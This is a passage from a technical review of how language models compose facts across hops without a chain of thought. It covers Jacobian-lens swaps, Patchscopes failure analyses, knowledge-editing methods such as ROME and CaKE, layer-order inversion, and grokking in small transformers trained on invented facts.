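Anthropic extended these tests to its Claude 4.5 models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. It uses a refinement of the logit lens called the *Jacobian lens*, which corrects for the way later layers usually transform a state. The researchers measured how small changes to a state at layer $\ell$ alter the final-layer states at the same and later tokens, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

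$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Each row of $W_U J_{\ell}$ is the direction for one vocabulary word at layer $\ell$. Moving a state along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" at some point.

To swap two concepts, the researchers put their directions side by side in a matrix $V$, read off how much of each the state contains, and exchange the two amounts:

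$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. If a state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 units of "ant", the swap gives it 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and changes nothing else. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

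On 50 two-hop prompts, the researchers replaced each bridge entity with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer matching the replacement became the model's first choice in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 percent with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These swaps could succeed trivially if the direction for "ant" already contains some of the direction for "6", because the swap would then insert the answer along with the animal. To rule this out, the researchers also swapped the answers directly, at various depths. Swapping the bridge entities took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth. The model therefore uses the bridge entity before it has computed the answer, as the sequential account predicts.

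A further experiment showed that most of the information a probe can decode about the bridge entity plays little part in reaching the answer. For each bridge entity, the researchers averaged the states from several prompts that imply it and subtracted the average over all entities. They then split this vector into a part made of Jacobian-lens directions, which accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and a remainder. Across 90 two-hop prompts, swapping the Jacobian-lens part changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the researchers kept activity along the original entity's lens directions at its normal values.

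Because the Claude experiments swapped the concepts at every token, they do not show where the model keeps the bridge entity. *MicroLens* (2026) locates it in a small open model, Gemma-3-4B-it. On the Dallas question, the Jacobian lens can read "Texas" at the word "Dallas" from layer 6 and at the last token from layer 23. It can read "Austin" at the last token from layer 26. Replacing Texas with California at the word "Dallas" alone made the model answer "Sacramento". The order in which the concepts appear matches what Biran and colleagues found with a different tool, at least for questions about capitals.

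### Late, weak and missing bridge entities

Swaps mostly reveal how a successful answer comes about. To study failures, Yao and colleagues divided the queries from Biran and colleagues into three groups. In the first, the model answers the two-hop question correctly. In the second, it fails, but it succeeds on another question with the same bridge entity and second relation. For instance, it might fail to name the capital of Dostoyevsky's country but manage it when a different clue points to Russia. In the third group, it fails on every such question. The models knew both single facts in all three groups. Patchscopes gave these results for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

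| | Correct | Fails here, succeeds elsewhere | Always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity found at end of first phrase (%) | 63 | 75 | 49 |
| Bridge entity found at final token (%) | 68 | 60 | 18 |
| Layer where it first appears at final token | 13.2 | 9.8 | 21.1 |
| Answer found at final token (%) | 57 | 23 | 18 |

The questions that always fail are fairly consistent with a late first hop. The bridge entity rarely reaches the final token, and when it does, it arrives about eight layers later than in correct answers. But the model often represents the entity at the end of the first phrase, so at least part of the problem is moving it to the final token.

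Lateness cannot explain the middle group, where the bridge entity reaches the final token about as often as in correct answers, and somewhat earlier. The higher layers must also be able to supply the second fact, since the model uses it successfully in another two-hop question. Yao and colleagues suggest that the final token's state encodes the entity too weakly to trigger the second lookup.

This diagnosis was tested with two repairs. Copying the state from the end of the first phrase to the final token usually worked better for questions that always fail, while back-patching worked better for the middle group. The first result supports the idea that the bridge entity never reached the final token. The second is ambiguous because back-patching might strengthen a weak signal, but it also gives the model more layers to work with.

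*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) separates these two effects better, since it changes the strength of the bridge entity's signal without adding any layers. It covers 100 questions about capitals, in which the bridge entity is a US state for half and a country for the other half. An automated procedure found features for the bridge entity in 97 of the questions. Suppressing those features lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their strength raised it, including on questions the model had answered wrongly. So a weak signal does seem to make some right answers less likely, though raising the probability of the right answer doesn't necessarily make it the model's first choice.

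The failures probably have several causes, and how much each contributes is unknown. Balesni and colleagues forced invented facts into the right order of layers and saw no improvement, which also suggests that storing facts at the right depth is not enough on its own.

### Why an edited fact often fails in two-hop questions

A late first hop can make a knowledge edit fail on two-hop questions. If an editor uses ROME to give John Lennon a different spouse, the edit works for "The spouse of John Lennon is" because the name passes through the lower MLP layer that ROME changed. In the two-hop question about "Imagine", the representation of Lennon may appear only above that layer. His key then never reaches the edited layer, and the model gives the old answer.

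Yao and colleagues describe all edits of this type with one formula:

$$\mathrm{FF}_{\mathrm{edited}}(x) = Wx + G(x)\,\delta(x)$$

where $\delta(x)$ is the change to the output and $G(x)$ is 1 if the input matches the edited entity and 0 otherwise. An edit therefore applies only if the entity passes through the right layer in a form that the edit recognizes. The old answer has to come from weights that the edit did not change, which is further evidence that a successful edit need not remove the original fact.

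Editing a higher layer, as the WISE method does, has the opposite weakness. If the edit changes who performed "Imagine", the model has already identified Lennon in the lower layers and may have begun to look up his spouse before the edit takes effect. As this account predicts, Yao and colleagues found that ROME did worse when the edited fact was the second hop, and WISE did worse when it was the first.

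The cost is large. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on MQuAKE-CF, a set of questions with two to four hops that depend on edited facts. LoRA is a form of finetuning that trains small matrices added to the model's weights, here in all layers:

| Method | Single hops correct (%) | Multi-hop questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 |
| WISE | 38.2 | 24.0 |
| LoRA on plain statements | 66.0 | 27.6 |
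| CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 |

Single-hop errors alone cannot explain ROME's low score. If a model got each hop right 86.8 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would still answer 57 percent of four-hop questions correctly, and a higher percentage of shorter ones.

### Repairs that follow from the diagnosis

If the second hop needs facts from lower layers, one solution is *back attention*, which Yu and coauthors proposed in 2025. It lets lower layers attend to higher-layer states at other tokens. In the running example, a lower layer at "is" could read the state at "Imagine" from a higher layer, where it already encodes Lennon. Back attention builds into the model the kind of transfer that back-patching finds by trial and error. Looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly, serve a similar purpose.

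CaKE changes the training data for an edit and keeps the architecture the same. To teach a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan, it finetunes the model with LoRA on three kinds of text. Some state the fact in different ways. Others make the model identify the person first and then recall the citizenship, which requires the new fact in higher layers. For example, one text describes three people wearing different colors and asks for the citizenship of the person in green. The rest use the new fact as a first step, for example by stating that Japan is on page 6 of a book and asking which page the person's country is on.

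Because the colors and page numbers are invented, the training texts don't reveal the answers to the test questions. These texts also give the model practice at combining the edited fact with others, which plain statements do not. The higher score may come from that practice rather than from placing the fact in particular layers, and the comparison in the table cannot show which explanation is right.

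CaKE also beat IFMET, a method that edits both lower and higher layers, by 57.3 to 23.2 percent. Storing a fact at both depths is evidently not enough for the model to use it in either hop. Larger models may need CaKE less, since LoRA training on plain statements already reached 53.2 percent on the multi-hop questions in Llama 3 70B Instruct, compared with 65.4 percent for CaKE.

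## Evidence against a strictly sequential pathway

Pan and colleagues summarize the prevailing view of latent reasoning as a chain of thought spread over the model's layers, each result feeding the next. Let $e_0$ be the source of the question, $r_0$ the first relation and $e_1$ the first bridge entity. On the strictly sequential account, the model works out each entity from the one before it:

$$e_{i+1} = F_i(e_i, r_i)$$

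A group of layers carries out each step $F_i$. Since a layer can only use what earlier layers have produced, a bridge entity should be readable at an earlier layer than any entity that depends on it. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", John Lennon should be readable at an earlier layer than Yoko Ono.

Most of the evidence for a sequential order comes from two-hop questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested questions with up to four hops and found some in which the final answer appeared before the intermediate ones.

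### Final answers that appear before the first bridge entity

The questions came from MQuAKE, a benchmark that lists every intermediate entity. The researchers tested GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B, and kept the questions for which a model got both the full question and every single hop right. They applied Patchscopes at two positions, the last token of the source's name and the last token of the question, and noted the earliest layer at which each entity appeared in the generated text. The table gives the averages:

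| Model | Hops | Correct questions | First bridge entity, at the source (layer) | Final answer, at the last token (layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

Five of the six rows follow the order the sequential account predicts. In the last row, the final answer is readable more than a layer before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this *layer-order inversion*. They also use the term when the answer is readable before a later bridge entity, as in Llama's three-hop questions, where the second bridge entity appears at the source only at layer 7.41.

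At the last token alone, the order in Llama's four-hop questions is completely reversed. The first bridge entity appears at layer 19.43, the second at 13.18, the third at 6.08 and the answer at 4.24. This is weaker evidence against the sequential account, because the model could work out the first bridge entity at the source, in which case it would not need to appear early at the last token.

Liu and colleagues report no inversion for two-hop questions on average, but some individual questions do show it. Among the questions for which both the first bridge entity and the answer were readable in Llama 3, the answer came first in 37.2 percent of 258 two-hop questions, 46.0 percent of 185 three-hop questions and 69.8 percent of 116 four-hop questions. If the order were random, slightly under half would be inverted, because some pairs appear at the same layer. The three-hop figure is therefore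 about what a random order would produce, and only the four-hop questions show a clear tendency towards inversion.

On average, Llama's answers become readable at around layer 10 for two-hop questions but around layer 4 for four-hop questions. If the model were working out the answer step by step at those layers, the longer chain should take more layers, so the early signal must come from something else.

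### Broad recall followed by selection

Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by extending the account of single-fact recall, in which MLP layers retrieve many facts about a subject and attention later extracts one. Applied to the Lennon question, their version works as follows:

1. At "Imagine", the lower MLP layers recall many related entities with different strengths. Lennon may be the strongest, but Ono can already be among them. Higher layers shift towards entities from later hops.
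2. At each later token, the model also recalls entities that fit the context as a whole. The song title and the word "spouse" may together make Ono likely before any layer represents Lennon clearly. Next-token training could encourage this, because it rewards a likely continuation however the model reaches it.
3. At the last token, attention in the deeper layers selects the entity that answers the question.

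They call the first kind of recall vertical, because it builds up over layers, and the second horizontal, because it builds up over tokens. Either can strengthen the other. They write the probability of the final answer $e_n$ to a question $x$ as a sum over routes $\pi$:

$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\, P(e_n \mid \pi, x)$$

Suppose the hop-by-hop route has a weight of 0.7 and gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, while direct recall has a weight of 0.3 and is right 40 percent of the time. Overall accuracy is then $0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75$. Earlier studies would have found a sequential pathway because it was the most common route.

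The formula holds for any set of mutually exclusive routes, so it doesn't by itself support this account over another. Liu and colleagues also show that their account can explain attention knockout, back-patching and the benefit of a chain of thought. But an account that allows any mixture of routes can fit almost any order of appearance, so its agreement with earlier results is weaker evidence for it.

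### Whether the early signal affects the answer

To test whether the early answer influences the output, Liu and colleagues reversed the procedure of causal tracing. They first ran the question with noise added to the source's input vector and saved the activations. They then ran it normally, replaced one activation with its noisy counterpart, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer $o$ fell:

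$$\mathrm{IE}(i, \ell) = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{patched}}^{(i,\ell)}(o)$$

Here $i$ is the token position and $\ell$ is the layer. The experiments separately replaced hidden states, MLP outputs and attention outputs at the source and the last five tokens.

In GPT-J, replacing low-layer activations at the last tokens reduced the probability more than replacing them at the source, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, replacing them at the last tokens had a much weaker effect than replacing them at the source. In both models, replacing deep attention outputs at the last token had a clear effect that grew with the number of hops, which fits the selection step.

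Liu and colleagues conclude that early recall at the last token acts like an intuition, which can bias the final choice without taking part in the earlier steps. The GPT-J result shows only that some information about the source reaches the last token early and matters. Because the noise enters only at the source, an activation at the last token can differ only through information that attention has already brought from there. That information could be the source's name or a bridge entity, and need not be the final answer.

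The two findings also come from different models. In GPT-J, the effect at the last tokens is strong, but the final answer doesn't appear before the first bridge entity in any of the averages. In Llama 3, the final answer does appear first in the four-hop averages, but the effect is weak. So there is little evidence that the early answers in Llama 3 help produce its output.

### Too little recall or too little extraction

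The same account suggests causes of failure other than a late first hop. Liu and colleagues examined the questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each hop on its own (842 for GPT-J and 1,294 for Llama 3). Entities from later hops appeared less often in the lower layers than they did for correct answers, especially at the last token, which the researchers interpret as too little recall. In the deeper layers, the right answer was often no more prominent than the bridge entities, which they interpret as too little extraction.

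Comparing the hidden states for each multi-hop question with those for its single-hop questions showed that the difference between correct and incorrect answers grew with each additional hop. A model may therefore fail to activate a fact in a long question even though it recalls the same fact when asked directly.

The evidence for poor extraction adds little beyond the error itself, since a model whose last layers strongly favored the right answer would normally give it. Weak recall in the lower layers is more informative, but a late first hop would also produce it. If Lennon appears late, facts about his wife will be missing from the lower layers too. To separate the two diagnoses, researchers would need to strengthen the later entities directly and check whether the answer improves without any extra layers for the first hop.

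### Answers that survive without the first hop

Liu and colleagues also cite *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), which found that models can answer some multi-hop questions after first-hop knowledge is removed. The paper searches for the attention heads, MLP layers and connections that a model needs to recall a fact by cutting one connection at a time and discarding those whose removal barely changes the answer's log-probability.

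However, the researchers removed wording from the prompt. One of their questions asks for the official currency of the home country of the fashion designer Thierry Mugler. Deleting the first hop would leave "The official currency of Thierry Mugler is". They report that GPT-2 and TinyLlama, a small open model, could still answer after deletions of this kind. They give one example and no success rate, and they note that the effect was much weaker in an aligned model.

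This result doesn't show that the model skipped the first hop. The weights still encoded that Mugler was French, and the shortened prompt is most sensibly read as a question about his country's currency, so the model may have recalled France without being explicitly prompted to. Biran and colleagues excluded such questions from their own tests because models might answer them through shortcuts.

*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* suggests that the model may instead merge two relations into one it has already learned. For example, "the language of the hometown of" a person is close to "the mother tongue of" that person, which takes one hop. The researchers found that the multi-hop circuit contained 83 percent of the components in the first hop's circuit, 70 percent of those in the second hop's and 71 percent of those in the merged relation's. Since the last two figures are nearly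 equal, they can't show which route the model takes.

A stronger test would use unlearning to remove one fact in a chain from the model's weights, then ask the multi-hop question. *Breaking Chains* (2024) describes this design. If the pathway is strictly sequential, a model that has unlearned that Elon Musk runs Tesla should be unable to name the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive. If it still outputs "Pretoria", it has another route to the answer, provided that the unlearning removed the fact and didn't just suppress it in direct questions.

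### Several candidates at once, and direct routes

"Parallel" can mean that a model considers several bridge entities at once, or that it recalls the final answer without waiting for any of them. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, found evidence for the first. In their example, the model must give the first letter of the color of a common banana. In the middle layers of Llama 2 13B, the logit lens shows "yellow", "brown" and "green" rising together, followed by the corresponding letters.

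They tested this on 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces, using four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each type of question, they fitted a linear map from the scores of 117 countries in a middle layer to the scores of the possible answers in the last layer. From about two-thirds of the way up the network, the map explained more than half of the variance on average. The pattern also held for invented people, whose birthplaces the models could not have learned.

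These results fit broad recall, but the order is still sequential, since the countries' scores rise before the answers' scores. Shalev and colleagues also acknowledge that the results are correlational, because they did not intervene on the countries' scores.

There is better evidence that models sometimes take a direct route. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave Llama 3 3B ten worked examples of a two-step task followed by a new case, without naming either step. When the task was to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym was usually readable inside the model before the answer. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the model answered correctly with almost no trace of the director. Across all tasks, 82 percent of correct answers had either a very weak or a strong trace of the intermediate result, so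 the model seems to process these tasks in two distinct ways.

The direct route was more common in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding came close to the answer's output vector. The fit of this shift explained 65 percent of the variation between tasks in how strongly the intermediate result appeared. The logit lens may account for part of this pattern, because it reads only the first token of a director's name. A second decoding method gave a similar but weaker relationship.

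A model can also use both routes for the same answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did on the Dallas question. Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from the roughly one in four prompts for which their method gave a satisfying explanation, so we can't tell from this example how often models do this.

### Noise, shortcuts and a test that could separate them

If the early readings are noise, layer-order inversion can be explained without broad recall or a direct route. Patchscopes often generates arbitrary text from low-layer states, and that text may contain a common country or city that happens to be the right answer. The inspection prompt makes this more likely because it describes Syria as a country in the Middle East and Samsung as South Korean. Recording only the earliest appearance also lets one chance match in a low layer determine the result for that question.

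Liu and colleagues tried to remove the noise by discarding generated texts that had little similarity to the question. A global filter removed the least similar 90 percent of all texts, while a local filter did the same within each question. For Llama's four-hop questions, this gave:

| Filter | First bridge entity, at the source (layer) | Final answer, at the last token (layer) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.61 | 4.24 |
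| Global | 5.93 | 5.76 |
| Local | 5.88 | 5.10 |

The inversion remains under both filters, but the gap shrinks from 1.4 layers to 0.2 with one and 0.8 with the other. The filters may also keep the most misleading noise, because a text about some capital city resembles a question about a capital whether or not the model has retrieved the right city. Discarding all output from the lowest layers would address the problem more directly, but the results shown for that filter are from GPT-J at the source, not from Llama at the last token.

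Shortcuts could produce a real inversion, because they let the answer appear before any bridge entity. Liu and colleagues required the model to know each individual fact, but this does not rule out shortcuts. They also describe none of the checks that shortcut-free tests use. Horizontal recall, as they define it, is hard to tell apart from a memorized association.

Their models are also small and old. GPT-J dates from 2021 and Llama 3 8B from 2024, and Liu and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test models with around 70 billion parameters. The swapping experiments on the newer Claude 4.5 models supported the sequential order, but they used two-hop questions, and Llama's averages also follow that order on two-hop questions.

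An experiment could separate these explanations by combining an invented first fact with natural later ones, as Balesni and colleagues did to rule out direct links between the source and the answer. It would also need to compare the right answer with others of the same kind, such as the right capital with other capitals. If all the capitals are equally readable in the low layers, the wording of the question is enough to explain why the right one is readable there. If the right capital stands out early for real people but not for invented ones, the model has probably memorized an association. If it stands out early for invented people too, the model must have combined the facts, even though Patchscopes could not yet read the bridge entity.

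That last outcome would not show whether the bridge entity was absent or only unreadable. A form of patching used by Khandelwal and Pavlick could help distinguish the two. They took a hidden state from a task that asks for the German translation of one word's antonym and inserted it into a task that asks for the Spanish translation of another word's antonym. On average, this raised the score of the Spanish translation of the first word's antonym. Because the inserted state came from a German task, the effect suggests that the state carried the antonym and not just a finished answer. The effects were weaker for answers with no readable intermediate result. Applying the same patch to the invented facts would show whether the early answer changes with the bridge entity. The main obstacle is finding enough correct answers to study, since Llama 3 8B got most of these questions wrong even with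 two hops and would probably do worse with four.

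## When transformers trained from scratch learn to compose facts

Researchers can rarely be sure which facts were already combined in a pretrained model's training text. Several groups have therefore trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, so that they know every two-hop question the model was trained on. These models learn to combine facts in a single forward pass, but ordinary transformers fail on questions whose second fact never served as a second hop in training.

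### Four kinds of two-hop question

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that most of this work uses. It has 2,000 invented entities and 200 relations, each with its own token. Every entity has 20 relations, each leading to a randomly chosen entity, which makes 40,000 single facts, called *atomic facts*. A random 95 percent are *in-distribution* (ID) facts, which the researchers use to build all the two-hop training questions. The other 2,000 are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) facts, which the model sees in training only as single facts. The standard training set contains all the atomic facts and 273,600 two-hop questions, about 38 percent of those the ID facts allow.

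Suppose that two of the ID facts are "Ann's boss is Bob" and "Bob's doctor is Cal", and two of the OOD facts are "Dee's tutor is Bob" and "Bob's landlord is Eve". They combine into four kinds of test question:

| First hop–second hop | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ID–ID | Who is the doctor of Ann's boss? | Cal |
| OOD–ID | Who is the doctor of Dee's tutor? | Cal |
| ID–OOD | Who is the landlord of Ann's boss? | Eve |
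| OOD–OOD | Who is the landlord of Dee's tutor? | Eve |

None of these questions appears in training, but the model has practiced each half of the ID–ID question separately. It may have trained on one question about the dentist of Ann's boss, Bob, and another about the doctor of Fay's coach, who is also Bob.

The model reads the first question as three tokens, "Ann boss doctor", and has to predict "Cal". Its state at "boss" can represent Bob, but the causal mask prevents that state from depending on the relation that follows. The state is therefore the same when the model reads the atomic fact "Ann boss" and has to predict "Bob".

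### Composition long after memorization

The main experiment used an 8-layer model with the GPT-2 design. The model reached more than 99 percent accuracy on the training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on new ID–ID questions had never exceeded 9.2 percent. That accuracy approached 100 percent with further training, but this took about 50 times as many steps as fitting the training data. Researchers call such late generalization *grokking*. On OOD–OOD questions, the only other kind that Wang and colleagues tested, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

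The delay depended on the ratio of two-hop training questions to ID facts, which is 7.2 in the standard version. This ratio is also the average number of training questions in which an ID fact is the second hop. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7 percent on new ID–ID questions before it had finished fitting the training data. The training set then contains about 95 percent of all possible ID–ID questions, however, so this generalization is less impressive than it sounds. Changing the number of entities while keeping the ratio fixed did not change the delay. Larger models needed fewer steps but showed the same pattern. No ratio led to any success on OOD–OOD questions.

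To find out what changed during the delay, the researchers used the logit lens and activation patching, and counted how often replacing a single state changed the model's top prediction. After grokking, the model answers "Ann boss doctor" as follows:

1. The lower layers recall that Ann's boss is Bob. By layer 5, the state at "boss" encodes Bob.
2. The layer-5 state at "doctor" still encodes the relation, because the model has not yet used it.
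3. The layers above combine the two states and retrieve Cal at "doctor".

At the start of grokking, the layer-5 state at "boss" already encoded Bob, but changing that state had very little effect on the answer. The effect grew strongly during grokking. The model had apparently memorized each training question as a whole and only later built the second step.

Wang and colleagues explain the switch by how much each solution has to store. Memorizing the training set takes one entry for every atomic fact and every two-hop question. The two-step solution needs the atomic facts in the lower layers, and a second copy of those that serve as second hops in the upper layers:

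$$N_{\text{mem}} = 40{,}000 + 273{,}600 = 313{,}600, \qquad N_{\text{gen}} \leq 2 \times 40{,}000 = 80{,}000$$

At a ratio of 18, memorization would require storing 724,000 entries, while the limit for the two-step solution stays the same. Weight decay favors solutions that need less storage, and stronger weight decay did make grokking faster.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) found some independent support for the second copy in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*. They measured how the number of two-hop answers a transformer can learn grows with its size. The results suggest that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer without a chain of thought, but only once to answer with one. However, they did not find the two copies when they looked for them with supervised probes.

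The same account explains the failure on OOD facts. No training question uses the identity of Bob's landlord as a second hop, so nothing in training rewards the model for storing that fact in the upper layers. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the layer-5 states encode the bridge entity and the second relation correctly on OOD–OOD questions too, so the failure comes after the first hop.

A second task supports this explanation. The model had to compare two entities, for example by age, which requires recalling two facts in any order. It again generalized only after long training, but this time it also worked on OOD facts. Patching showed that the model looks up both values at the same time in the lower layers, where all the atomic facts are stored, so it needs no second copy. Greenblatt found a similar contrast in Claude Opus 4.5, which could usually add two recalled numbers but could rarely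 use the sum to look up an element.

### The second hop is the obstacle

Wang and colleagues tested only questions with two OOD facts, so they could not tell whether one OOD fact was enough to cause failure. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations of ID and OOD facts and found that the model learned in three stages. It first memorized the training set, then learned to answer new ID–ID questions, and much later learned to answer OOD–ID questions. It never learned to answer ID–OOD or OOD–OOD questions.

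They then removed some ID facts from the second hop of every training question. The model could still learn "Bob's doctor is Cal" as an atomic fact and use it as a first hop, for example to find Cal's landlord. But it failed on new questions that needed the fact as a second hop, while its performance on other questions did not change. So the model has to practice each fact in the second position, even if it knows the fact and can combine facts in general. It learned to use a fact there earlier if the training questions used it there more often.

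A model trained only on two-hop questions, without atomic facts such as "Ann's boss is Bob", still generalized to new ID–ID questions, but it took longer. Ye and colleagues attribute the faster learning with atomic facts to the state at "boss", which atomic facts and two-hop questions share. Training on the atomic fact pushes this state towards a form from which the model can predict "Bob", which narrows down the forms it can take in two-hop questions.

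The shared state also explains why OOD facts can serve as first hops. "Dee tutor" produces the same state in an atomic fact as in a question, and over time this state comes to resemble the states for Bob that ID facts produce. The upper layers can then use it without having trained on it. This worked when 80 percent of the atomic facts were ID, but not when the share was 50 or 30 percent, or when the researchers removed the ID atomic facts from training. Ye and colleagues therefore call the success illusory. That seems too strong, since the model does answer questions by combining a fact it learned only on its own with another fact, but the success is clearly fragile.

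The pattern also held for three hops. Of the eight possible combinations of ID and OOD facts, the model learned to answer only those in which the second and third facts were both ID.

### A readable bridge entity is not enough

Ye and colleagues used *cross-query patching* to find where the model represents the bridge entity. For example, they might take the state at "boss" from "Ann boss doctor" and insert it at "coach" in "Gus coach dentist". If the model then names the dentist of Ann's boss, Bob, the state must represent Bob in a form that works with another relation. This is a stricter test than checking whether the answer changes, because the new answer has to match the inserted entity. Patching succeeded mainly in the middle layers at the position of the first relation. During memorization, it almost never succeeded anywhere.

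The bridge entity was nevertheless easy to read during memorization. The researchers decoded the layer-5 state at the first relation in two ways. They either applied the logit lens to it directly or inserted it into another question and decoded it after the remaining layers:

| Decoding | First fact | During memorization (%) | Once the model answers ID–ID questions (%) | Once it also answers OOD–ID questions (%) |
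|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | ID | 92.1 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| Direct | OOD | 67.7 | 81.3 | 99.8 |
| After remaining layers | ID | 97.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| After remaining layers | OOD | 83.7 | 98.6 | 99.7 |

For ID facts, direct decoding found the bridge entity in 92.1 percent of cases before the model could combine facts at all. A readable bridge entity therefore can't explain why the model succeeds. The middle column supports the same conclusion for OOD facts, since the bridge entity was readable in most cases but the model still failed on OOD–ID questions. Ye and colleagues report no significant gap between ID and OOD facts at this stage, but direct decoding shows a gap of 17.5 percentage points.

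Similarity between states tracked success better. For each bridge entity, the researchers averaged the states that different ID facts produced and measured how closely each state matched this average. The match improved as accuracy on ID–ID questions rose. States from OOD facts moved towards the same average later, as accuracy on OOD–ID questions rose. During memorization, the model could represent Bob in many different ways, each readable as "Bob". Later, it used nearly the same representation whichever fact led to him.

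A model can also use a bridge entity that cannot be read out. In another experiment, the researchers left out the ID atomic facts but kept the OOD facts and the two-hop training questions. At first the model could name some bridge entities when asked for them directly, but it lost this ability while it continued to improve on new ID–ID questions. So when a decoding method finds no bridge entity in a pretrained model, as happened for some multi-hop questions in the previous section, that is only weak evidence that the model skipped it.

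### What atomic facts teach the upper layers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used the same data and an 8-layer model to explain why the second hop fails. They first ruled out a problem with the bridge entity. In a two-hop question from the training set, they replaced the layer-5 state at the first relation with a state for the same bridge entity from a different atomic fact. They also changed the second relation so the model could not rely on an answer it had already begun to form.

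Early in training, the model usually failed after this swap. Swaps with states from ID facts began to work as accuracy on ID–ID questions rose, and those with states from OOD facts began to work later, as accuracy on OOD–ID questions rose. By the end, the upper layers could use a state for Bob from either kind of fact, so the remaining obstacle had to be the second lookup.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing what the upper layers do in the two cases. When the model learns the atomic fact "Bob landlord", the lower layers can retrieve Eve at "landlord". The upper layers then only have to turn a state that already represents Eve into the output "Eve". In the question "Ann boss landlord", the layer-5 state at "landlord" does not yet contain the answer, so the upper layers have to read Bob from the position of "boss" and look up his landlord. No amount of training on the atomic fact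 requires them to do this.

Two experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers tried to predict the final-layer state from the layer-5 state with a single matrix:

$$h^{L} \approx W h^{5}$$

The linear map worked almost perfectly on held-out examples of atomic facts but much less well on two-hop questions, which suggests that the upper layers still had to do nonlinear computation for those questions. This evidence alone is not conclusive, because a linear map can also carry out some lookups, as Hernandez and colleagues found for relations in GPT-J.

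The attention experiment is more direct. For atomic facts, the researchers prevented the relation from attending to the entity in three consecutive layers. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this in the lower layers but changed little when they did it in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, they blocked attention from the second relation to the first. This had almost no effect in the lower layers, but in layers 6 to 8 it reduced accuracy to nearly zero. So the model needs attention in the upper layers to retrieve the bridge entity for a two-hop question, but not to retrieve the entity for a single fact.

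This largely agrees with Wang and colleagues, who say that OOD facts are missing from the upper layers. It adds a reason why ordinary training on those facts does not put them there.

### Training the upper layers on hidden states

If this diagnosis is right, the upper layers should be able to learn the missing lookups without any new two-hop questions. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a model that had finished its standard training. They collected the layer-5 states that represented each entity and each relation in the two-hop training questions. To teach the model that Bob's landlord is Eve, they fed the states for "Bob" and "landlord" into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to output "Eve". They did this for all the OOD facts, alternating with rounds of standard training so that the model kept its other abilities.

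Accuracy rose substantially on both ID–OOD and OOD–OOD questions. The extra training took 7,750 steps, compared with 3.5 million for the standard training. But it could begin only once the model represented each entity consistently.

The result is good evidence for the diagnosis, but it does not show that the model has learned to use new facts as second hops, because every OOD fact in the test had already been trained in the form a second hop requires. A fact added later would need the same training.

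### Sharing weights between lower and upper layers

A more general fix is to share weights between the lower and upper layers. A looped transformer, for example, does this by running one block of layers two or more times. A fact stored in the block is then available on every pass, so the model doesn't need a second copy.

Wang and colleagues had already tried this by sharing weights between the first four layers and the last four. The model learned to answer OOD–OOD questions, but much more slowly than ID–ID questions. Zhang and colleagues tested the same arrangement on all four kinds. They used two architectures, and they also trained models on real facts from Wikidata. The table compares the looped models with their ordinary one:

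| Model | Facts | ID–ID (%) | OOD–ID (%) | ID–OOD (%) | OOD–OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, GPT-style | Invented | 100 | Over 80 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Looped, GPT-style | Invented | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Looped, Llama-style | Invented | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| Looped, GPT-style | Wikidata | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Looped, Llama-style | Wikidata | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives lower figures for the looped model on invented facts, 80 percent on OOD–ID questions and 60 percent on OOD–OOD questions. The difference may come from model depth, since deeper looped models did better and a 4-layer one reached only about 10 percent on OOD–OOD questions. The paper does not report results for an ordinary model trained on the Wikidata facts, so those rows do not show how much of the success comes from sharing weights.

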